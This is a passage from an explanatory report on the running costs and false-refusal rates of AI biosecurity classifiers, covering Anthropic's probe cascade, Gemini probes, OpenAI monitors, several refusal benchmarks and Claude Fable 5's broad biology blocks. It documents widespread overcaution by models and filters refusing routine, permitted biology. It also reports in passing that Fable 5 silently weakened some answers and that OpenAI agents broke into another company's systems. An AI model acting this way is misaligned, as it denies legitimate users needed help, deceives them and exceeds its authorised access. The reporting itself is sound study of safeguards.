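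Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much computation a probe saves over a separate classifier, using Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose size and structure are public. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Passing one token through the 4-billion-parameter version, a plausible size for a small separate classifier, takes about 8 billion. That is roughly 21,000 times as many operations, and the researchers treated the computation the probe needs as effectively zero.

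A probe that raises too many false alarms would still be expensive, because each alarm sends an exchange to the larger classifier and increases f in the formula. The researchers changed the training in two ways to prevent this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger a flag. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each training label covers the whole exchange, so an ordinary penalty would teach the probe to give harmless openings a middling score. With the new weighting, the probe receives little penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm.

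On a set of earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to let it block users on its own. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either one alone.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. When that score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores, 55 per cent from the probe and 45 per cent from the classifier. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier.

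The table gives the cost of each system relative to the older pair of classifiers, which the researchers set at 100.

| System | What reads every exchange | Share passed to a larger classifier | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.5 Haiku for the request, a smaller model for the answer | None, since there is no second stage | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude 3.5 Haiku | None, since there is no second stage | 150 |
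| Cascade of two classifiers | A model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5 | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | A linear probe | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

The cascade formula accounts well for the last step. With a probe that costs almost nothing, the total is 0.055 × c₂, compared with 0.433 × c₂ for the cascade of two classifiers. The ratio is 7.9, which matches the table's figures. The saving in practice was smaller than the best laboratory result. On the collection of jailbreak attempts, a probe made the system, at some settings, 100 times cheaper than running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything. On live traffic, with 5.5 per cent passed on, the equivalent saving is about 18 times.

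The researchers presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations after outside reviewers accepted it. But its cost figures are based on Anthropic's own traffic and hardware, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### Whether 3.5 per cent and 23.7 per cent make about 1 per cent

The table compares the cost of safeguards with that of other safeguards, but doesn't show their share of the cost of running Claude. One could estimate that share by combining the two papers' figures. If the older pair had an overhead of 23.7 per cent and the new system costs 3.5 per cent as much, the new overhead is 0.035 × 23.7, or about 0.8 per cent. This seems to confirm Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent.

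The agreement is weaker than it looks because the two baselines differ. The 23.7 per cent figure was for two Haiku-sized classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical weapons. The system set at 100 in the 2026 table used one Haiku-sized classifier and one smaller one to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet against all CBRN weapons.

The papers also seem to have counted cost differently. In the 2025 traffic sample, answers made up only 3 per cent of the text, so having a larger model read them could have raised the classifiers' cost by about 3 per cent at most. But Cunningham and colleagues reported a rise of 50 per cent. They may have used traffic with longer answers, or counted the extra work of checking an answer as the model writes it, which the 2025 estimate left out.

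Anthropic's 1 per cent figure uses yet another baseline, the overhead "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models, so a classifier with the same running cost adds a smaller percentage to the total. The shadow trial ran on Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper to run, so the overhead there was probably above 1 per cent. The calculation shows that Anthropic's figure is roughly the right size, but it cannot confirm the exact number. Others still rely on both figures. *Exstill* (2026), a November paper on processor design, gives 23.7 per cent and roughly 1 per cent as Anthropic's overheads.

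### Amodei's 5 per cent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher number in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that the classifiers were "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. Inference means running a trained model. Fortune (2026) dated the essay to 26 January, less than a month after the shadow trial ended.

Five per cent of the total bill is an overhead of about 5.3 per cent. This need not contradict the 1 per cent figure. Amodei did not name the models, and a classifier that adds 1 per cent to the cost of running Opus would add several times that percentage to the cost of a model that is several times cheaper to run. He may also have been describing older classifiers that were still in use, because the new system was only on trial in December.

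Amodei's figure is more useful for judging what Anthropic paid, because it describes the classifiers in the company's products rather than a research system or a trial. But he gives it without a method or a breakdown, in an essay that argues for regulation. It also applies only to "some models", so the average across everything Anthropic sells could be lower.

### Google's probes for Gemini

In the same month, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They compared probes with Gemini models prompted to judge each request, testing how well each detected requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes made about as few errors as the prompted models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

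They also built a cascade, but unlike Anthropic's, it sends a request to the language model only when the probe is uncertain. If the probe is confident that a request is harmless or that it is an attack, its classification is final. This saves a little more computation because clear attacks need no second check, but the language model can't correct the probe when it is confidently wrong. When the cascade passed 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

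Kramár and colleagues also reported that a cascade of this kind could outperform Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Passing 8 per cent of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on everything, if those requests were of average length, so the one-fiftieth figure must come from a setting that passes on fewer or shorter requests.

Overhead per conversation leaves out the cost of training a classifier, which can be large when inputs are long. Gemini accepts inputs of around a million tokens, and Google's probes trained only on short texts missed most attacks hidden in very long ones. Training on long inputs could fix this, but the activations were too large to fit in the chips' fast memory, and training cost 22 times as much. Google found new probe designs that did almost as well after training on short texts alone. A firm that could not find such a design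 would face a large training bill.

Google has put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. The published results concern cyberattacks, not biology, and the paper gives no overhead for Gemini as a whole. Kramár and colleagues cited the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as evidence that separate classifiers for checking inputs and outputs had become standard. This suggests that the "system-level interventions" among Deep Think's biological safeguards included some kind of classifier, but it doesn't show how large the classifier was or what it cost.

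### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published higher percentages, but neither is for its biology monitor alone. In October 2025 it wrote that safety reasoning had used as much as 16 per cent of total compute in some recent launches. A 16 per cent share of the total is equivalent to an overhead of 19 per cent on the rest.

The 16 per cent figure covers the reasoning model that OpenAI uses to apply its safety policies across many subjects. For image generation and for Sora 2, its video model, it checks outputs step by step as the system produces them. For biology, it checks only what the fast topic classifier passes on, so biology's share is probably small, but OpenAI has not reported it separately.

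The 16 per cent was also a peak. OpenAI said it often launches a model with stricter policies and a relatively large amount of checking, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks in use. A safeguard may therefore cost less to run a few months after launch.

The second figure is for monitoring OpenAI's own AI agents, rather than users seeking biological weapons. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, reports an overhead of roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between tasks. The checks look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts by the model itself to defeat safeguards.

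OpenAI's monitoring has the same general design as Anthropic's probe system. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. But the overhead of OpenAI's monitoring is about 20 times Anthropic's stated 1 per cent. In a cascade like this, a first check with almost no overhead keeps the total low only if it passes on little traffic and the next check doesn't use much compute. OpenAI's next check may use much more, because its investigators examine an agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions, which is far more to read than one question and answer.

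### Who bears the cost

Anthropic and its customers may both have paid for the classifiers. Anthropic's account of the new classifiers described the older overhead as making its models more expensive to use, which implies that customers paid. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "cut into our margins", which implies that the firm absorbed some of the cost. Anthropic does not list the classifiers separately in its model prices, so customers cannot tell how much of the cost they pay.

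The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that OpenAI's 20 per cent figure reflected internal research and that the firm would not pass the cost on to customers. That answer covered OpenAI's own training and testing. The firm later extended the monitoring to all work in which customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, use tools. In the model's system card, OpenAI acknowledged a "significant compute cost" but gave no number.

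Anthropic screens every conversation with a protected model, so the cost of running the classifiers is spread over programmers, students and all other users, and each pays very little. But wrongly blocked answers mostly affect biologists and others whose work resembles what the classifiers look for. A firm can cut its compute bill without helping these researchers, since a cheaper classifier may block just as many of their questions.

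The classifiers also benefit people who have never used the product, because an attack with a biological weapon would harm them too. Amodei called this harm a negative externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. He pointed out that some developers had no classifiers, that nothing required the others to keep theirs, and that a company could lower its costs by removing them. He feared this could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards even though all would be better off if everyone kept them.

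That temptation grows with the size of the overhead. At the research system's overhead of 23.7 per cent, a firm that removed its classifiers would cut its cost of serving customers by about a fifth. At Amodei's 5 per cent it would save a twentieth. At Anthropic's 1 per cent it would save about a hundredth, which is unlikely to decide price competition between firms.

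## How often legitimate biology work is blocked

The classifiers' burden on biologists is harder to measure than their running cost. One published figure for how often Claude models refuse or block requests is 0.036 per cent, and another is 76.6 per cent. Much of the gap comes from differences in what was counted.

### Three rates that people confuse

The published figures measure different things:

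- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifiers block, whether rightly or wrongly.
- The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate biology requests that they block.
- The share of wrong flags is the proportion of all blocks that fall on legitimate requests. It equals 100 per cent minus precision, the measure OpenAI reported for its monitors.

A firm can find its flag rate by counting blocks. To find the false refusal rate or the share of wrong flags, someone has to read requests and judge which were legitimate, and experts can disagree about whether dual-use requests are.

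A low flag rate can hide a high false refusal rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of a firm's conversations are about advanced biology, all of them legitimate, and that its classifiers block a fifth of these and nothing else. The firm can truthfully report a flag rate of 0.2 per cent (0.01 × 0.2), even though its false refusal rate for advanced biology is 20 per cent.

The same calculation gives an upper limit. If the classifiers block a share F of all traffic, and legitimate advanced biology makes up a share a, they block at most F ÷ a of that biology. At a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent if the biology makes up 1 per cent of traffic, but 50 per cent, which rules out very little, if it makes up 0.1 per cent.

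In a second invented example, one conversation in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and the classifiers flag 0.05 per cent of conversations. Of the 500 flagged in every million, at most one is malicious, so at least 499, or 99.8 per cent, come from people who meant no harm. Catching every attacker would not bring that share below 99.8 per cent unless the classifiers also flagged fewer harmless conversations.

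Medical tests for rare diseases have the same property, and doctors still use them. Some of the 499 people may also have asked for content the firm prohibits, out of curiosity or to test the system, and the firm would count those blocks as correct. The share of wrong flags therefore depends on whether one judges the request or the person making it.

### Anthropic's flag rates

Sharma and colleagues reported the first figure in January 2025. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, the smallest rise of any system they compared. The rise was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The sample is large enough to show that the classifiers don't block a large share of ordinary conversations, but too small to measure a rate below 1 per cent accurately.

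A year later, Cunningham and colleagues gave flag rates on Anthropic's production traffic for the four systems whose costs the previous section compared.

| System | Flag rate | Blocks per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers ("last generation") | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 0.050% | 500 |

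Cunningham and colleagues also cite the 0.38 per cent from 2025 as the previous generation's refusal rate, but their own table gives 0.073 per cent. The figures come from two different systems, and both can fairly be called the previous generation because both pair an input classifier with an output classifier. The 0.38 figure is for the research system of January 2025, and the 0.073 figure is for the later version used as the baseline in the 2026 cost comparison. The 2025 figure is also the difference between refusal rates with and without classifiers, whereas the 2026 figure is the share of queries the system refused.

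The researchers also set the later version's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A low flag rate on ordinary traffic was therefore partly a design target. It is weak evidence of how the classifiers treat specialised biology, which may be scarce in such a collection.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. A rate of 0.050 per cent is 87 per cent lower than 0.38 per cent, but about a third lower than 0.073 per cent. The final system blocked more than the two intermediate designs, but it had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks of the four and by far the lowest cost.

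When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it told customers that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since Claude Opus 4. A tenth of 0.38 is 0.038, and half of 0.073 is about 0.037, so the claims closely match the flag rates of the two intermediate designs. If Anthropic based the claims on those rates, "false positives" meant blocks across all traffic. Customers could not have learned from the claims whether fewer of biologists' questions were being blocked.

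### Blocks on advanced biology

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report gives a much higher false-positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search. The rate rose from 17.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent when Anthropic retrained its classifier to test jailbreak proliferation, its remedy for newly reported attacks. Anthropic took about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, trained on variations of the earlier half and measured how many attacks in the later half succeeded. That share fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Anthropic thought the retrained classifier was probably blocking more general biology, and that extra training examples of harmless advanced biology could correct this.

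GPQA contains only about 105 biology questions, so if Anthropic used all of them, the retrained classifier blocked about four more than the original. The original already blocked more than one in six, which matters more. These classifiers were experimental, and the ones Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 may have done better or worse. Exam questions also differ from the questions researchers ask at work. Even so, the original's rate is the closest Anthropic came in 2025 to publishing a false refusal rate for advanced biology. It is more than 200 times the flag rate of 0.073 per cent, but both figures can be right, as the first invented example shows.

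The same report describes how Anthropic checked, before the release, that its classifiers covered a broad range of harmful biology. It ran them on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of practical troubleshooting questions, and they blocked the question or the answer 72.3 per cent of the time. Anthropic presented this as a success. It noted that the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information, and it did not expect to block every question. Blocking such a question may protect against an attacker with a failed procedure, but it also stops a virologist with the same problem in a licensed laboratory, unless Anthropic has vetted and exempted her.

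### What users ran into in 2025

Anthropic's help pages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that false refusals also affected people outside biology. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that the classifiers are sensitive to patterns that resemble disguised text, such as encoded data and git commit hashes, the long codes that programmers use to label versions of their software. These probably cause blocks because Anthropic trains its input classifiers to catch ciphers, and a string of random characters looks like one. Long or complicated standing instructions could also cause a block.

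The page advises developers to avoid biology where their product doesn't need it, which is reasonable for a shopping assistant but doesn't help a laboratory. It also advises them to write software that detects a block, retries the request on Claude Sonnet 4 and logs the event. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says users of the Claude app can similarly continue the conversation with Sonnet 4. Fallback makes a false refusal less harmful because the user still gets an answer, though from an older model. Flag rates don't measure whether the user then got a good answer or gave up.

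Researchers who use models as agents have fewer ways to recover from a block. An agent that designs a protein may predict a structure, generate a candidate, choose a sequence and run a simulation, and a refusal at any step ends the job. In another hypothetical example, if each of ten steps has an independent 5 per cent chance of a block, the agent finishes about 60 per cent of the time.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 test in which three of six leading models refused every task that involved protein-design software. Some caution was understandable, because the test examined a dual-use skill. But Weidener and colleagues, who work at a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, had also seen refusals on tasks their field considers routine. One firm's model gave useful answers while another's refused the same prompts in the same week. They set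 out to measure the difference.

### Questions about biology

In 2026 three groups outside the large AI firms published tests of false refusals. SecureBio's test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), covers the simplest requests. It has 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates, and each prompt passed three rounds of review. The experts decided that models should refuse 398 of the prompts when a member of the public asks, and should always answer the other 144. These include how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. Ten of the test's 24 themes are close to dangerous topics but not dangerous themselves, and together they contain 60 of the 144 prompts.

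The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller models then judged by majority vote whether each response contained the substance of what the user asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, and a vague substitute counted as a refusal.

Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 per cent, while the other heavily protected Claude models answered between 86.3 and 89.4 per cent. A few models from other developers, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.20, answered between 95.3 and 97.8 per cent.

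The refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered in the themes close to dangerous topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes them as errors of judgement about borderline risks and calls over-refusal a minority problem among generally available models. That is right for most users, but Sonnet 4.6 refused the equivalent of about 34 of the 144 prompts. If nearly all of those were among the 60 prompts close to dangerous topics, it refused more than half of the questions an infectious disease researcher is most likely to ask. Marshall and colleagues also found that Claude models, more than other firms' models, refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

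BioTIER probably understates the burden on working scientists. Of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, 149 concern dual-use research that the experts would let models discuss with verified scientists. The test assumes an unverified user, so it counts refusing these prompts as correct, even when a researcher without special access has a good reason to ask.

### Requests for research work

Models refuse more often when asked for design work than when asked for an explanation. RefusalBench contains 141 protein-design requests in 47 groups of three, and only the target protein changes within each group. The benign version uses a human protein with no biosecurity concerns, such as EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. The other two versions use proteins from sources under progressively stricter controls. Each of 19 models received every request five times. Panels of other AI models classified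 most of the responses, and no model judged a response from a model by its own maker.

The table sets these results for benign requests beside the BioTIER results for harmless questions.

| Model | Harmless questions refused in BioTIER | Benign protein-design requests refused in RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11–14% | 33.3% |
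| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% |

GPT-5.5 almost never refused SecureBio's harmless questions but refused more than half of the benign design requests, so its measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test. Together, the four Claude models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused 10.1 per cent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 per cent of benign requests to design an enzyme.

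Weidener and colleagues also compared successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused everything that 4.6 had refused, plus 23 more of the 141 requests, 21 of them benign. The researchers measured the change with Youden's J, here the refusal rate on the most sensitive requests minus the rate on benign ones. Perfect separation scores 1, and refusing everything or nothing scores 0. Opus 4.6 scored 1.000 − 0.333 = 0.667, and Opus 4.7 scored 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234. Opus 4.6 already refused all of the most sensitive requests, so the new refusals added no protection that the test could detect.

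This result is in tension with Anthropic's earlier claims of falling false positives, but both can be true. A company that stops blocking programmers over their commit hashes can block more protein designers and still have a lower overall flag rate, if there are many more programmers. The same model's results on BioTIER were less severe. Opus 4.7 refused more harmless questions there than Opus 4.6 did, but its successor, Opus 4.8, refused about as many as the other Claude models. Anthropic's blocking became much broader in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked most biology questions.

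RefusalBench could overstate how often models refuse legitimate requests. It has only 47 benign requests, built from templates, so a classifier that reacts to one phrase could refuse many of them. The researchers reran 36 of the requests under four different standing instructions, and the refusal rates for the two Claude models tested moved by no more than 6.7 percentage points. That rules out the standing instructions as the cause, but the templates could still be inflating the rates.

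### Multi-step tasks with real data

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to laboratory practice. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks, most of which include data files for the model to analyse. Sixty-one are routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, a step towards an antivenom. The other 46 are fictional tasks with a concealed biosecurity risk that a model can find only by examining the data. Wintermute and colleagues gave every task three times to each of 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and files.

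Refusal rates across the 16 combinations ranged from 7 to 74 per cent for routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent for concealed-risk tasks. Claude Opus models had the highest rates for both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed-risk ones.

Most of the refusals came from filters that the firms apply before the model works on the task. Filters blocked GPT-5.5's attempts at 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4 per cent. In a second version of the test, the researchers asked models only to judge whether each task was acceptable. Filters still blocked 40 per cent of GPT-5.5's attempts on routine tasks, and the model wrongly rejected another 20 per cent. A biosafety officer might therefore have trouble getting a model's second opinion on a proposal.

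The refusal rates on the two sets of tasks had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the filters were mostly reacting to the wording of requests. Published research on pathogens uses terms such as "immune evasion", so routine tasks contain many words that sound dangerous.

The researchers warned against treating every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, because the tasks are to some extent dual-use and a developer may reasonably choose to be strict. They argued only that a model that refuses such tasks is stricter than the journals that published the work. A figure of 74 per cent therefore shows how much published science a model will not help with, which is a broader category than false refusals. About a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result.

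Each team's interests may have influenced what it counted as legitimate work. LatchBio, which runs a platform for biological data analysis and has customers who lose time to blocks, co-wrote BioSecBench-Refusal. SecureBio works to prevent biological attacks, and several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no part in its design or analysis. The biosecurity group found fewer wrongful refusals than the two companies did, as one might expect from their interests, but the tests also covered different kinds of work, which alone could explain most of the gap.

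### Why harmless work sets off a block

Outsiders cannot see why a commercial system blocked a request, because users usually see a single refusal, whichever of the firm's safeguards caused it. LatchBio therefore tested six publicly downloadable classifiers on 40 of its routine tasks and 33 of its concealed-risk tasks. None of these classifiers protects Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, and most were built to catch many kinds of harmful content. The tests can show what errors classifiers make on biology, but not how often the commercial ones make them.

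According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the tasks these classifiers blocked most often were ones that named a familiar disease or hazard. Five of the six blocked a task on controlling malaria through mosquito genetics, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. The classifiers often blocked tasks for irrelevant reasons. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which blocked 22 of the 40 routine tasks, classed the Ebola test as abuse of a code-running tool.

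One of the six was gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released for other developers to use, which writes out its reasoning. It blocked 11 of the 40 routine tasks. On the malaria task, it correctly identified the work as defensive but classed it as a violation, on the grounds that a specific engineering design would still give meaningful uplift. This is a different error from reacting to a disease name. LatchBio's instructions allowed defensive work only if it provided no such uplift, and under a rule that strict, useful help with dual-use research will often count as a violation.

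### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's main published figure is the precision of its monitors, the share of flags that are correct. About a third of the reasoning monitor's flags were wrong on the hard test set of July 2025, but readers cannot work out from this how often biologists are wrongly flagged. The share of wrong flags could be higher in real traffic because dangerous requests are much rarer there, or lower because ordinary harmless questions are easier to classify.

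The figure also leaves out legitimate researchers whom the system blocks as intended. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule against detailed dual-use help, blocking a vaccine researcher who asked for such help would count as correct. GPT-5.5's results in the outside tests probably reflect both a similar rule and mistakes in applying it.

Google's description of the biological safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gives no error rates, so the best evidence on Google's false refusals comes from outside the company. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused very little harmless biology in either BioTIER or RefusalBench. A protein designer refused by Claude Opus 4.7 could usually get help from Google, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to loosen its classifiers.

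Google then became stricter. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on 2 July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 per cent of the prompts that models should refuse, up from 45.5 per cent weeks earlier. Almost all of these refusals came from Google's filters, whereas all of the earlier ones had come from the model. Gemini's results on harmless questions changed by at most about two percentage points.

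The researchers took this as evidence that a firm can add protection without blocking more legitimate work. The result supports that claim for general biology questions. But GPT-5.5 also answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions while refusing most benign requests to design a protein, so the new filters could have made Gemini refuse more research requests without affecting its result on this test. Weidener and colleagues had run their test in May.

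Developers can use the same prompts on their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which another developer published in November, includes results on all 542 BioTIER prompts and scores both refusals of harmless requests and answers to dangerous ones. According to the report, the benchmark measures refusals under a policy for general users. Whether a virologist gets an answer would still depend on how a firm treats dual-use research and whether it grants her an exception.

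## When most biology questions were blocked: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, but had an older model answer most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic intentionally made its classifiers broad enough to stop school-level questions as well as requests a weapons developer might make.

### Scope and the safety margin

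A classifier's scope is the range of content its developer wants it to block. This content should score highly, whatever threshold the developer sets. Anthropic's staff set the scope when they write the constitution. If the constitution puts school genetics in a restricted category, the classifier learns to give school genetics a high score, and it is working as intended when it blocks a genetics homework question.

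In August 2026, Anthropic explained its choice of what to block in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It wants to block clearly harmful content and dual-use content. It also blocks some content that is very probably harmless but resembles dual-use research, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

The margin exists because classifiers make many of their mistakes near the edge of their scope. If the edge ran exactly between dual-use and harmless content, some of those mistakes would let dangerous answers through. If a developer moves the edge into harmless territory, the mistakes mostly affect harmless requests. The margin also helps catch disguised requests, since Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

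Even experts would struggle to say where the dual-use band ends. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Other scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

### Why the scope grew

Anthropic said its earlier classifiers blocked "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries". It had built them mainly to keep people without training from getting extended help. With Fable 5, it worried about well-funded teams that already include scientists. Such a team would ask many of the same questions as a drug company, and a classifier trained to recognise obvious weapons content would miss those questions.

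Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 sets out two thresholds, one for each kind of attacker. CB-1, which closely resembles the 2025 threshold, covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic treated Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and concluded that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

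The evidence was mixed. Specialists who tested a version without safeguards praised its command of the literature, and several said it gave design help that few people could provide on demand. They also found it weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. In another test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, and it beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic pointed out that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls short of showing that the model could design a dangerous virus.

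Adding the new classifiers was again a precaution, since the model had not crossed the higher threshold. They run alongside the classifiers Anthropic introduced in 2025.

Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. Training a classifier to separate dual-use research from harmless biology takes repeated rounds of work, and the firm said waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". A broad classifier is easier to build because it has fewer fine distinctions to learn. Releasing Fable 5 with one let programmers and office workers use the model from June, while biologists waited. Anthropic knew this would frustrate biologists but judged that misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic.

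An admission by Anthropic weakens that argument. The company thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing these attempts. The classifiers could still hinder teams that cannot steal the model, but they would not restrict anyone who had stolen it.

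### What happens to a blocked request

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead of Fable 5, and the app notifies the user of the switch. At launch, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8. Opus has its own, narrower classifiers, which could also block a request for weapons help.

Fallback matters little to a person who asks how cells divide, but much more to someone whose work only the newer model does well. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. Buyers of Fable 5 could not use this ability.

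The protection also depends on how much worse the fallback model is at biology. If it were nearly as good, blocking would do little to hinder either legitimate users or attackers. The gap can be small on some tasks. In one published comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5, which later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, scored 0.55. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on an older version of the test. Anthropic considered these differences immaterial for known weapons. Its case for the wider scope rests on harder research tasks, which the test does not cover.

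When a request was blocked, developers using Fable 5 through the API received only a refusal and a reason code unless they had set up a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this interfered with outside evaluations of the model, most of which ran through the API. Evaluators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search its logs to see which answers had come from Opus 4.8.

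Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure covers cybersecurity and other blocked subjects as well as biology and, like the flag rates for earlier models, does not show how much biology the classifiers blocked.

### What users ran into

The complaints began within hours. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked Fable 5 how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the types of cancer are, and Claude switched to Opus 4.8 before answering. The first question is more about the internet than about biology, which suggests that mentioning disease could be enough to trigger the classifier.

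Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic had conceded in Fortune that "some benign requests" might be blocked at first (Nolan, 2026). Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, was among the researchers who criticized the blocking. In a post reproduced in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, he summarized the model's responses as "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

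Some of the anger was about a different safeguard. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests about building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. Biologists had reason to complain about how broad their blocks were, but Fortune (2026) reported that the biology and cybersecurity restrictions openly redirected people to a less powerful model. By 11 June Anthropic had changed the AI-development safeguard so that it also triggered a fallback.

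Anthropic then withdrew the model after a US export-control order of 12 June, and restored access around 1 July with the biology blocks still in place. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected screenshots of flagged questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot of his flagged request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and called the model "as useless as before". The notice users saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

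Screenshots show that such blocks happened but not how often, because few people post screenshots of questions that were answered.

### A test on exam questions

By 11 June someone had tried to measure the rate in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which appeared on the website seconds0 without an author's name. The test used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions covering dozens of subjects. The tester put every question to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, with the same instruction to reply with only a letter. A script counted a question as blocked if the system returned a usage-policy error, so nobody had to judge whether an answer amounted to a refusal.

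| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
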